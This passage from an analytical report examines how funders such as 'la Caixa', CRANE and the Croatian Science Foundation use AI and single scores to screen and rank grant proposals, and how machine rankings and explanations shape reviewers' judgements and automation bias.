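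Readers reinstate a proposal when they think it might deserve a full review, so the 46 reinstatements don't show that the software was wrong 46 times. To find out whether the readers' doubts were justified, the foundation has to look at what happened to those proposals next, and the published 2025 figures don't include how many reached an interview or won a grant.

The software's rejections can be checked for the earlier rounds. None of the 30 proposals the readers would have reinstated in 2022 reached an interview. One of the 35 they reinstated in 2023 did, but it didn't win a grant. If these 65 proposals had been as good as the average application, about ten would have reached an interview and around four would have won funding. So the software seems to have been mostly right about how the foundation's own process would treat them.

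Carbonell Cortés and colleagues conclude that the readers are important for rescuing wrongly flagged proposals, but their data support this only weakly. The readers reinstated many proposals that then failed, and they discarded the two known winners in their pile. They may still be worth having, because each reinstatement requires one extra peer review and could save an excellent project. But nobody has yet published an example of a reinstated proposal winning a grant.

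The 46 reinstatements also give no information about the 76 proposals that the readers left rejected. The high rate of disagreement could reflect careful reading, which would be reassuring, but it could equally reflect random doubts.

### The evaluators' objections

After the trial, the foundation held a workshop with the readers, and many of them were sceptical. One objection was that the software would learn the biases of a fairly small group of reviewers who return every year. The foundation had checked its past selections for bias, including by gender and geography, and found no evidence of it. It also said it was already trying to diversify and enlarge its pool of reviewers. That should help with future data, though the models will keep learning from the old scores for some time.

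The readers also said they couldn't approach a proposal neutrally once they knew an algorithm had marked it for removal. They discussed whether the foundation should hide this from them, but the foundation objected that they would then have to assess every proposal thoroughly, and the time saving would disappear. Instead, it wants to remind them that wrongly rejecting a good proposal is a much worse mistake than sending a weak one to review.

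The foundation's answer about the lost winner is less convincing. It said that readers are responsible for rescuing unusual proposals, but acknowledged that their incentive to accept the software's recommendation may explain why they didn't. It also described the readers' evaluation as superficial. This safeguard is weak because it depends on people spotting unconventional ideas while quickly reading a proposal they know the software has marked down.

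Many evaluators doubted that the system was worth the effort. The selection process costs about 3% of the programme's funding, or roughly €750,000 on a budget of €25 million. Even if that cost fell in proportion to the number of proposals, rejecting 13% of them early would save only about €100,000, before subtracting the cost of the software and the readers. The foundation replied that it cares more about reducing the workload on remote reviewers than about saving money, and that it sees the programme as a proof of concept for larger funders. Bouzón-Arnáiz, who defended the system in *Nature*, said that good reviewers are hard to find and will refuse if the workload is too big. Some reviewers had complained about being sent immature proposals.

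The screening saved reviewers time, but less than it might seem. The 122 flagged proposals each needed two quick readings, or 244 in total. If the 76 rejected proposals would otherwise have gone to three reviewers each, the foundation avoided 228 full reviews. The saving is worthwhile only if a quick reading takes much less time than a full review.

Some evaluators preferred a lottery among the proposals that pass the initial screening because they thought it would be cheaper and fairer. The foundation rejected this because around 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are immature, and a lottery might fund some of them. It also ruled out a lottery after peer review because it considers the interviews essential.

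The objection that Carbonell Cortés and colleagues take most seriously is that applicants whose proposals the readers reject can't contest the decision or use the readers' feedback to resubmit. The programme never offered an appeal against ordinary peer review either, but the researchers argue that the new step needs one because the people confirming the rejection look at the proposal only briefly and have a reason to agree with the software.

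### CRANE's "AI triage"

CRANE is funded by a grant from EPSRC, the research council that supplied two of the calls in the British test. In the summer of 2026, CRANE invited proposals for short projects under the title *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*. It offered up to about £580,000 in total, in awards of at most £50,000, enough for about a dozen projects at the maximum award.

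In its June call document, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment". It said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. Both would assess applications against seven criteria, including research quality, deliverability and value for money. In slides for a briefing the same month, CRANE (2026) said that AI might play a part in its evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations".

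CRANE disclosed that it might use AI, but it didn't make clear that an application might never be read by a person. An applicant could reasonably have taken "initial assessment" to mean a summary or a provisional score for the human reviewer. The two assurances about people also didn't protect applications that the software removed, because those applications had no reviewer to hold accountable and never reached the panel's ranking.

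On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals to the call before any human saw them, and that academics were dismayed. One of the call's themes was how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control when people work with AI.

CRANE's documents cover data security in more detail than accuracy. CRANE promised that any use of AI would respect the confidentiality of proposals, and that it would share them only with its management team and peer reviewers. This matters in cybersecurity, where a proposal may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. If an outside company ran the tool on its own servers, that company would have received the proposals too. Even perfect security, however, would not prevent the software from rejecting the wrong half of the proposals.

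The call's timing made the episode more awkward for UKRI, which announced changes to its own assessment in the same month. Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* lists AI-assisted assessment among them, but UKRI planned to begin with a retrospective trial comparing AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised to keep expert human judgement central to every decision. CRANE is a grant holder, not part of UKRI, and ran its own call, but it used AI to assess live applications for UKRI money, while UKRI planned to test AI on past applications first.

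Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported on 5 October that CRANE would reassess all the applications, including those that had passed. That is fairer than adding the rejected ones back, since every applicant then faces the same process. But it puts pressure on the timetable, because CRANE had planned to announce results by 11 September and to have all projects finished by the end of June 2027. A nine-month project that starts after the beginning of October can't meet that deadline.

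### Why the two cases went differently

The biggest practical difference is the share of applications each funder rejected. The foundation's software and readers removed 11% of applications in 2025, while CRANE's tool removed half. Technopolis Group notes that the decisive choices in a competitive call often occur in the middle of the distribution. A cut at the halfway mark falls within that range, which a cut at the bottom tenth mostly avoids.

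The accuracy of CRANE's tool is unknown. If it ranked proposals about as well as the best model in the British test, rejecting the lower-ranked half would eliminate about 31% of the applications that reviewers would have put in their top tenth, compared with 3.5% if only the bottom tenth were rejected. Even if the tool is considerably better than that, the loss would be hard to defend without any human check.

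The foundation also had several years of proposals in a stable format, and it tested the software for a whole round before relying on it. It found it couldn't do the same for its innovation programme, where it had too little data and the proposal structures and criteria had varied too much. CRANE was running the main call of its first phase and let applicants use a free format, so it can't have had much comparable material of its own. Its call document mentions no earlier trial.

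A human check would have taken CRANE little time. The longest proposals it accepted were 4,000 words, which takes about 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so quickly reading 100 of the tool's rejections once would have taken at most 27 hours. That might not have been enough for a sound judgement, as the foundation's experience shows, but it would have given someone the chance to object.

Funders that are interested in AI generally don't go as far as CRANE did. In *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook based on work with 13 funders including "la Caixa", Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) say explicitly that they don't advocate automated funding decisions. The Swiss National Science Foundation, another of those funders, has used machine learning to match proposals with reviewers and to analyse review reports. Mistakes in these tasks can still do harm, but they don't eliminate an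 application before an expert has seen it.

Applicants in both cases had no established way to challenge an AI-assisted rejection. CRANE's applicants got a second review because enough people complained in public. The two funders' legal positions also differ, partly because one had people confirm each rejection. A later section covers these legal differences.

### Why false rejections stay invisible

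When reviewers reject an application, they leave scores and comments that the applicant or another expert can examine. If software alone rejects it, there is no comparable record, so neither the funder nor the applicant can show that the decision was wrong. A screening system may therefore make mistakes for years without anyone noticing.

The funder does see the results of applications that pass, but these can be misleading. In 2025, "la Caixa" sent 638 of 714 proposals to review and funded 34, which is 5.3% of those reviewed and 4.8% of the total. The higher success rate among reviewed proposals is not evidence that the screening worked, because it would have been the same if the foundation had removed 76 proposals at random and still funded 34.

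The same figures give a rough idea of how many good proposals might be missing. Suppose that the flags, and the readers' decisions to confirm them, carried no information at all. The 76 rejected proposals would then have succeeded as often as the others:

76 × 34/638 ≈ 4.05

About four of them would have won grants. Because the budget is fixed, funding those four would have meant turning down four other projects. The programme therefore loses only the difference in quality between the two groups, but the rejected applicants who would have won miss out on the whole grant.

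A useless screen would be expected to lose four winners, and the 2022 trial suggests that this one does better. At that trial's rate of one lost winner among 86 rejections, the 2025 round would have lost about one. But that estimate rests on a single proposal, from a round whose applicants had presumably written their proposals before ChatGPT existed. A model that judges proposals by how their language resembles earlier ones could do better or worse now that many applicants use AI to write, and there is no way to tell which from the live rounds.

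Retraining could make the problem worse. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues explain that, as the system evolves, its examples of weak proposals will include those rejected at the screening stage, even though these have no peer-review score. If the software wrongly rejects an unusual project and the readers agree, the next version may learn that similar projects are weak and become more likely to reject them. The foundation relies on the readers to keep such errors out of the data, but in this case the readers would have missed the error.

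The foundation's system does produce some evidence, because proposals that only one or two models put in the bottom class still go to peer review. In 2023 just one of them reached an interview, and it didn't win funding. This suggests that the unanimity rule leaves a reasonable margin of safety, and that the foundation could perhaps reject more proposals without losing many winners. Directly testing the proposals on which all three models agreed would take the kind of sample review described earlier.

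Human filters also create invisible rejections. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) describes how UKRI already limits how many applications an institution can submit to some calls. One recent call allowed each organisation to lead only one. Universities must then choose among their own researchers, and UKRI never sees the proposals they turn down. A UKRI-commissioned review found anecdotal evidence that institutions may be less experienced at parts of this selection and make worse choices as a result. UKRI is also testing early rejection by its own staff. It is therefore fairer to compare AI screening with these methods than with a system in which experts read every application. Staff can at least explain a rejection when asked, but their explanations don't show how many good proposals were lost.

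CRANE's promise to reassess everything offers an unusual chance to measure false rejections. The measurement would be most useful if the new reviewers didn't know which proposals the software had rejected. Even then, a rejected proposal could win the second time without the software having made a mistake, because reviewers disagree so much that a second human review would change some outcomes anyway.

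There would also be too few winners to draw a firm conclusion. Even if 9 of 12 awards went to proposals that the software had passed, a random split into halves would do at least as well about 7% of the time. CRANE would learn more by comparing the reviewers' scores for all the proposals in the two halves. It does not appear to have published any outcome yet.

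## What does a single score lose in mixed and borderline cases?

A funder that wants to set a cutoff in a ranked list needs one number per application, but reviewers and software usually start with marks on several criteria, often from several reviewers, and all of those marks are uncertain. Combining them does little harm when an application is clearly excellent or clearly hopeless, because almost any method gives the same outcome. The choice of method can decide the outcome for borderline applications and for mixed ones, including those that divide the reviewers.

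### Trading one criterion against another

Suppose a funder scores applications from 1 to 5 on novelty, impact and method. Application A gets 5, 5 and 2, and application B gets 4, 4 and 4.

| How the funder combines the marks | A (5, 5, 2) | B (4, 4, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.0 | 4.0 | Tie |
| 40% novelty, 40% impact, 20% method | 4.4 | 4.0 | A |
| 25% novelty, 25% impact, 50% method | 3.5 | 4.0 | B |
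| Only the lowest mark counts | 2 | 4 | B |

A's lead over B is 1 − 3w, where w is method's share of the total weight. A wins if w is less than a third, and B wins if it is more. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the order without any new information about either project.

Sociologists use "commensuration" to mean turning different qualities into amounts on one common scale, as prices and grant scores do. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, quotes the sociologists Espeland and Stevens, who called the practice "inherently interpretive, deeply political, and too important to be left implicit". Lee's term "commensuration bias" covers reviewers who weight the criteria inconsistently or unfairly. It also covers weightings that seem reasonable to each reviewer but together work against the funder's goals.

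Her main example from grant review is the NIH, which told reviewers to weigh its criteria as they saw fit. In an analysis of 32,546 applications from 2010, a one-point change in the mark for approach, which is mostly about method, was associated with a 6.7-point change in the overall score, compared with 1.4 points for innovation. These figures make sense only if the overall scores are on the NIH's 10-to-90 scale for final results. Approach therefore counted nearly five times as much as innovation, although the NIH never set that ratio.

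The ratio may be right, since a brilliant idea is of little use if the study can't test it. But Lee also cites a survey in which NIH reviewers associated the most innovative projects with unproven or difficult techniques. An unusual project may therefore gain little from its novelty and also lose marks for its method.

One response is to write down the rule for combining marks. The organisers of AAAI 2013, an artificial intelligence conference, wanted exciting but imperfect papers, so they told reviewers how to turn marks on eight criteria into a recommendation. Under these instructions, which many reviewers ignored, a paper earned a "strong accept" if it had a 5 or 6 out of 6 on any criterion and no 1s. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) point out in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* that a clearly written paper could qualify while being below average on everything else.

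Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the rule from the reviews instead. Each review contains criterion marks and an overall recommendation. Their algorithm looks for a single rule that never lowers the recommendation when a mark goes up and that stays as close as possible to what reviewers actually recommended. "Close" here means the smallest total of absolute differences. They prove that, within a broad family of measures, only this one meets three conditions:

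1. If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the rule gives it too.
2. If one paper's recommendations are at least as good as another's when both sets are sorted, the rule doesn't put it lower.
3. No reviewer can pull the rule towards their own view by misreporting it.

The proof covers a simplified setting in which every reviewer reads every paper and all reviewers agree on the criterion marks. The rule then gives each paper the median recommendation. In a test on 9,197 reviews from a 2017 conference, 79.2% of the papers the method selected had been accepted by the conference. About a fifth of the places would have gone to different papers, though some of that difference may come from the organisers' judgement rather than the weighting.

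AAAI used the method in 2022. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) disputes several of its assumptions and results. The paper reports a trade-off between meeting some of the three conditions and capturing what most reviewers agree on.

More recent data suggest that reviewers don't use a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analysed 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers mark soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating (0 to 10) when the other marks were low and about 1.2 when they were high. If grant reviewers think the same way, a simple total rates mixed applications higher than reviewers would, because reviewers would give A less credit for its two 5s after seeing the 2.

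Kitch and Shah also estimate that nearly 16% of the conference's decisions would change if every reviewer combined the criteria the same way. This figure probably overstates the effect of personal weightings. Reviewers could only give even-numbered ratings, while the common rule can produce any value in between, so rounding alone can create a gap of up to one point. A reviewer may also have given a low overall rating because of a problem that none of the three criteria covers.

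A better rule may not remove the problem. Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences, to argue that grant reviewers often can't avoid commensuration bias. A standard voting paradox illustrates the kind of difficulty. Suppose three applications rank X, Y, Z on novelty, Y, Z, X on impact and Z, X, Y on method. X then beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so no ranking fits all three comparisons. Software that compares applications in pairs can produce the same circle. The Bradley–Terry formula would then give X, Y and Z equal strengths, and a funder couldn't tell from the output whether the result was a circle or an ordinary three-way tie.

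### When reviewers disagree

The marks 5, 5 and 2 can also come from three reviewers judging the same criterion. The appeals committee of the Croatian Science Foundation (HRZZ) found similar sets in September 2026, when it considered objections to funding decisions in two research calls. According to the Croatian news site srednja.hr, the committee cited 5, 5, 2 and 4, 4, 1 as examples of one evaluator bringing down a whole project.

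If three reviewers give marks of 5, 5 and 2, the average is 4, the same as for three 4s. The median is 5, which doesn't reflect the low mark, and the minimum is 2, which doesn't reflect the two high ones. HRZZ uses both the total and the lowest mark. Under the rules in its *Natječaj Istraživački projekti (IP-2026)* (2026), three reviewers mark each full proposal from 1 to 5 on four criteria, for a total between 12 and 60. A proposal fails if any reviewer gives it 2 or lower on any criterion, or 12 or less overall. A proposal with eleven 5s and one 2 therefore fails with 57 points, while one with a 4 and three 3s from each reviewer clears both thresholds with 39.

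A case like the first one doesn't trigger HRZZ's procedure for disagreement between reviewers. A review counts as an outlier if its total is at least 6 points from the average of the other two, and here the totals are 20, 20 and 17. Separately, HRZZ's *Panel evaluation guidance (stage 2)* tells panels to make sure that the reviewer's comments justify every score of 1 or 2. This safeguard only works if the comments are informative, and the appeals committee found that some evaluators still gave thin explanations or contradicted themselves.

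When a mark is an outlier, HRZZ can send all three reviewers each other's comments and give them five days to adjust their marks. The committee found that reviewers often kept their original marks and that gaps of six points or more sometimes remained. It wants HRZZ to commission an extra review in such cases, which the rules already allow. It also suggests starting the procedure whenever marks on one criterion differ by three points or more.

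Whether another review would help depends on why the reviewers disagreed. If their marks scatter around a shared view with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest and lowest marks would differ by at least three points in about one in twelve groups of three reviewers, by chance alone. An average is a reasonable summary of that kind of scatter, and a fourth reviewer would make it more reliable.

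Suppose three reviewers give a proposal 5, 5 and 2, for an average of 4. The reviewer who gave the 2 may have noticed that the sample is too small to answer the research question, in which case the right score is close to 2. Or that reviewer may have misread the method, in which case the right score is close to 5. The average is wrong in both cases, and someone has to read the comments to find out whether it is too high or too low. It is also possible that all three understood the project but disagree about what makes research in their field worth doing. More reviews would show how common each view is, but they wouldn't settle which one the funder should adopt.

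A rule based on the lowest mark also makes random scatter more harmful. Take a proposal that deserves a 4 on all four criteria, and suppose that reviewers' marks vary around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.7 before rounding. Each mark then has about a 1.6% chance of coming out at 2 or lower. With 12 independent marks, the chance of at least one is 18%. The committee also suggested using four reviewers per project to make the averages more reliable. If HRZZ kept its threshold, that would mean 16 marks, and the chance of failing would rise to 23%. (The real figures are probably lower, because one reviewer's marks tend to move together and panels can challenge a 2.)

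### How certain is the order?

Even when the reviewers broadly agree and the weights are settled, a small lead means little. For example, a 0.3-point lead is weak evidence that one application is better when each has three reviewers and a single reviewer's score typically varies by a standard deviation of 1 point.

1. The average of three scores has a standard error of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.
2. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82.
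3. The lead is 0.3/0.82 ≈ 0.37 standard errors.
4. About 64% of a bell curve lies below 0.37, so there is about a 64% chance that the leader is really better.

"Better" here means that the application would average higher if a very large number of similar reviewers scored both. The calculation assumes that, before the reviews, any difference in quality was equally plausible. In a real call, most applications are fairly close together, so part of any observed lead is probably luck. With average scores as reliable as those of the Norwegian funders described earlier, the 64% falls to between 60% and 62%.

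Under the original assumptions, the funder would need a lead of about 1.34 points to be 95% sure. If the lead stayed at 0.3 points, the funder would need about 60 reviewers per application.

The same reasoning gives an interval around each application's rank. A lead of more than 1.6 points, or 1.96 standard errors, can count as clear. An application's best plausible rank is then just below the applications that clearly beat it, and its worst is just above those it clearly beats. The table applies this to an invented call with 20 applications and five grants, with average scores from 5.35 down to 2.50 in steps of 0.15.

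| Rank | Average score | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.35 | 1 to 11 |
| 5 (last to be funded) | 4.75 | 1 to 15 |
| 6 (first to be rejected) | 4.60 | 1 to 16 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 1 to 20 |
| 16 | 3.10 | 6 to 20 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 10 to 20 |

No application is certain to belong in the top five, and only the bottom five clearly don't. The intervals would be even wider if they had to hold for all 20 applications at once. The application ranked first is still much more likely to deserve a grant than the one ranked tenth, but the difference between fifth and sixth place, which decides who gets the money, is almost pure chance.

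Real competitions also have many submissions close to the cut-off. Kitch and Shah model ICLR 2026 as accepting the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings. In this model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer of the paper moved their rating by a single level.

Narrowly missing one grant can also reduce an applicant's later funding. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a 2018 study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands who scored just above or just below the funding cut-off. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. The study didn't find that research done with the first grant explained the gap, so a difference in scores that was mostly noise seems to have led to a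 lasting advantage.

### Can two applications be "on a par"?

More reviewers would narrow those intervals, but the philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some comparisons would stay open even with perfect information. Chang holds that two comparable things can be "on a par", a fourth possibility beyond the three usually assumed (better, worse or equal).

The argument starts with a panel that knows everything about A and B and judges neither to be better. If A and B were exactly equal, even the slightest improvement to A would make it better than B. Now suppose A's applicants improve their data plan, which raises the mark for method from 2 to 2.1. The improved version, A+, is clearly better than A, but the panel may well still not judge it better than B. In that case, A and B were not equal to begin with.

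The remaining possibility is that A and B can't be compared. Chang argues against this using Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, so composers and sculptors can be compared. Chang then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo, and argues that one small improvement can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones. Mozart and Michelangelo must therefore be comparable, even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

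If Chang is right, a system that gives each application a single score cannot represent this situation, because B would need the same score as both A and A+, though A+ is better than A. A range of acceptable weights can represent it. Suppose the panel thinks method should count for between 20% and 50%, and that no exact figure is correct. A+ then beats A at every weight in the range, while both beat B at 20% and lose to it at 50%.

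The second step seems weaker than the first. Comparability might fade gradually over many small steps, just as removing a single grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap. Some philosophers think the puzzle arises because "better" is vague. Who is right makes little practical difference to a funder, since on either view adding another reviewer or decimal place would not settle the comparison.

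A more practical objection is that budgets are fixed, so a funder with one grant left for A or B has to choose between them. Having to choose doesn't make the chosen application better, and it doesn't require the funder to rank applications that will all be funded. The funder can choose A for another legitimate reason, such as the balance of its portfolio, or by a draw, which a later section covers. It shouldn't then tell B's applicants that their project was weaker.

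A more convincing version of the objection is that a funder can decide what "better" means for a call by publishing exact weights in advance. If method counts for 20%, A is better than B for the purposes of that call, and the question is settled. This seems right as an account of fair procedure, and public buyers work in much the same way. The funder still has to make the hard judgement, but it does so when it sets the weights, before anyone knows who will benefit.

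This reply fails if reviewers may weigh the criteria as they like, or if the weights are hidden inside a model. It is also weaker when totals tie. HRZZ breaks ties by comparing marks for excellence and then for feasibility. That is a legitimate choice, but it gives excellence extra weight in those cases without measuring anything new.

### The case for a single score

Scores make reviewers more consistent than unaided judgement would, or at least give them a shared standard. In HRZZ's *Reviewer evaluation guidance (stage 2)* (2026), every mark has a written description. For example, a 2 for feasibility means substantial risks in key parts of the project and serious doubt that the team can deliver. A proposal that doesn't credibly address research integrity can't get more than 3 for excellence, however well written it is. HRZZ also asks reviewers to use the whole scale and warns against "useless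 averaging of scores", meaning giving every proposal a similar mark.

Scores also make large calls manageable. HRZZ received 440 applications in the larger of its two calls. A panel that had to compare that many sets of marks without totals would probably rely on reputation or first impressions.

The best argument for scores may be that they limit favouritism. A committee with no fixed weights for its criteria can stress novelty when a friend's project is novel and method when the friend's method is sound. If the weights are published, a member who wants to help a friend has to change a mark, which leaves a record. HRZZ publishes a ranked list for each panel, along with anonymised review results for the proposals it turns down. The appeals committee could object to the scores of 5, 5 and 2 only because three people had written down numbers.

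The protection is incomplete because, under HRZZ's threshold, one hostile reviewer can block a rival's project by giving it a single 2, unless the panel decides that the comments don't support the score. Using the median would reduce the effect of a hostile score, but also that of a low score from an honest reviewer who had found a real flaw.

These arguments support recording marks and combining them by a known rule, but not discarding the components afterwards. A funder can rank by total score and still show its panel the marks on each criterion, the spread between reviewers and the plausible range of ranks. That takes more of the panel's time, but mostly for applications near the cut-off, where the total is least informative.

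### What AI adds

Human scoring already causes all of these losses, but AI screening can make them harder to see, partly because its output looks more exact than it is. In the invented example with five applications, the last grant depended on the difference between 4.82 and 4.80. If the model's scores had the same standard deviation (0.29) and correlation with the reviewers' average (0.26) as Gemma's in the British test, the chance that reviewers would also prefer the application with 4.82 would be about 50.5%. Even if the scores were a full standard deviation apart, the chance would be only 58%.

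Running the model more often doesn't solve this. If single runs vary by half a point, about 4,800 runs per application would make the difference between 4.82 and 4.80 statistically significant. The funder would then know which application the model scores higher on average, but little more about which one reviewers would prefer. The spread of human reviewers' scores at least partly reflects their different judgements of the project, whereas the spread across runs of one model mostly reflects chance in how it generates text. A narrow spread across runs is therefore not evidence that experts would agree.

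The weighting is also harder to find. The "la Caixa" classifiers have no criteria, so the foundation can't say how much weight they give to method. A language model can be given written criteria and still combine them in a way that nobody specified. Kitch and Shah estimated how human reviewers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each turned criterion marks into an overall rating. They used about 27,000 reviews from each group, all of papers submitted to ICLR 2024. For the same marks, GPT-4o's rating typically differed from the human one by about 1 point on a 10-point scale, and Llama's by about 2.3 points.

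Both models date from 2024, and Kitch and Shah present the comparison as a case study, not a general judgment of language models. But it shows that a funder could change its effective weighting by switching models, even if its published criteria stay the same. An update from the supplier might have the same effect.

AI could also make weighting more consistent. GPT-4o's scores followed its own implicit rule much more closely than human reviewers' scores followed theirs, with about a quarter of the squared error, though some of this may be because GPT-4o used a narrower range of marks. Llama was only slightly more consistent than the humans, so using AI doesn't guarantee consistency. Consistency also isn't always an advantage. When reviewers weigh criteria differently, an unusual project may get a reviewer who values what it offers, whereas a single model scoring the whole call applies the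 same hidden weighting to every applicant.

A funder can instead have the model mark each criterion separately and then apply the published weights. This is better than asking for an overall score, but the published weights may still not match each criterion's actual influence on the ranking. Suppose a model's marks for clarity have a standard deviation of 0.8, but its marks for method have a standard deviation of only 0.2 because it rarely detects serious flaws. With equal weights, clarity would have about four times as much influence on the ranking as method. Human marks can have the same problem, but language-model scores tend to cluster tightly, so a funder should check the spread of marks on each criterion before relying on the weights.

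AI can also weaken the written comments, which a panel needs when the scores don't settle a case. The Croatian appeals committee said there was reasonable suspicion that some evaluators had used AI to write reviews to fit scores they had already decided on. The committee didn't say how many reviews it suspected, but HRZZ's rules make the practice tempting. In the first round, the score takes precedence over the comments, which serve only as feedback to the applicant, and evaluators have to make the comments match the score.

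In the second round, panels are supposed to judge whether a review is sound partly by checking that its comments match its scores. A language model can easily write a plausible paragraph justifying either a 2 or a 5 for the same proposal, and either would pass that check. A panel facing marks of 5, 5 and 2 would then have three well-argued reviews and no good way to tell which reviewer had found something in the proposal.

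## How does a machine ranking change evaluators' work?

Without a machine ranking, evaluators work out what each application proposes and score it with no suggested mark. A ranking gives every application a position before evaluators start, so their job becomes checking the list for mistakes. Most will read it from the top. They can move on if they agree with a position, but may have to explain why if they disagree.

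Human panels already rely on other people's scores to some extent. At UKRI, for example, panel members look at the reviewers' scores before giving their own. But unlike a bare machine ranking, those scores come from several reviewers, who often visibly disagree, and are accompanied by comments from people who have read the proposal.

### From reading to checking

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to shift towards the first number they see. A reviewer who would have given an application 4.5 might settle on 3.8 after seeing that the software gave it 3.1. Some shift can be reasonable, because the software's score may contain information the reviewer lacks, but shifting further than that information justifies is a mistake.

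The British test gives a rough idea of how far that is. Suppose a reviewer wants to estimate what a large group of reviewers would think on average, and has two scores to go on, their own and the machine's, each measured in standard deviations from its own mean. If two humans correlate at h, the machine correlates with one human at m, and their errors are unrelated, the machine's share of the total weight should be

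w = m(1 − h) / (m(1 − h) + h − m²)

For the British reviewers (h = 0.24, m = 0.19), that is about 40%, because one reviewer's opinion is so noisy that even a mediocre second opinion helps a lot. For panellists (h = 0.38, m = 0.14), it is only about 20%.

This supports adding the machine's score once, though, rather than showing it to every reviewer. If three reviewers each move their scores 40% of the way towards the machine's, averaging them cancels some of the reviewers' own errors but none of the machine's.

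Automation bias is broader than anchoring: it is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have changed the decision. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes it as a drop in vigilance. According to Longterm Wiki, Mosier and Skitka (1998) distinguished two kinds of error, and experienced airline pilots made both. The first is following a wrong recommendation, such as rejecting a good project because the software marked it down. The second is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a fatal flaw in the project ranked third.

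A ranking also affects how evaluators spend their time. Someone with ten hours for 40 applications can give each one 15 minutes. With a ranked list, they might spend 25 minutes on each of the top 20 and five on each of the rest. That would be sensible if the list were accurate. But with a ranking as good as the best one in the British test, nearly a third of the applications in reviewers' top tenth would fall in the bottom half of the list. Five minutes may be too little for an evaluator to recognize how strong they are.

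Disagreeing with the machine takes more work than agreeing, and that work rarely improves the result when the machine is usually right. In the "la Caixa" trial, a reader who approved every flag without opening a proposal would have lost one eventual winner, the same one that the two conscientious readers lost. A funder therefore can't easily tell a careful checker from a careless one by looking at results. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to check an AI system gets harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable.

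For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each, and gave some of them better AI recommendations than others. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. The HBS AI Institute revisits the study in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*

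Over several years, evaluators may also get out of practice. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* gives the example of a manager who reads fewer job applications and becomes less sure what a strong candidate looks like. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it seems plausible for grant review, where reviewers learn what is ordinary in a field largely by reading ordinary proposals. A panel that sees only the proposals the machine ranks in the top half has no easy way to relearn this.

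### The MIT Solve experiment

The best direct evidence comes from MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that runs yearly competitions for technology with a social purpose. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened real applications to Solve's 2024 health equity competition. They were 72 experts (Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates), 113 business undergraduates, and 43 students and recent graduates from a leadership programme.

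The researchers drew 48 of the 531 applications at random. The screeners had to decide whether each one should go on to full review, using five criteria:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The project has at least reached the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the competition's question.
4. It depends on technology.
5. It is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

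Solve's staff regard the first and last as subjective and the other three as objective.

Lane and colleagues prompted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, separately for each criterion and included examples from the previous year's decisions. Each time, the model gave a percentage chance of passing and an explanation of around 200 words. The researchers turned the percentages into recommendations by failing any application that got less than 75% on any criterion, which left 20 of the 48 applications passing. They admit that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary and that the percentages aren't true probabilities.

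Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation on each criterion, or those recommendations with explanations. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application. Everyone could read the full application and open an AI-written summary, so even the condition without recommendations included some AI.

The table gives the share of applications that screeners passed.

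| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail, objective criterion | 40.7% | About 20% | About 20% |
| Fail, subjective criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |
| All applications | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The recommendations made screeners stricter overall, but the explanations made a clear difference only for applications GPT-4 would have failed on subjective grounds. Screeners who saw no recommendation passed about three-quarters of those applications. A recommendation without an explanation lowered that share by 20 percentage points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 11.5.

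This makes sense if people check explanations when they can and treat them as a reason to agree when they can't. A screener can check GPT-4's explanation that a project has no prototype, but has nothing specific to look up if the explanation is that the project isn't good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. Lane and colleagues point out that the model generates its explanation by the same process as its recommendation, so the explanation isn't a record of how it reached a conclusion.

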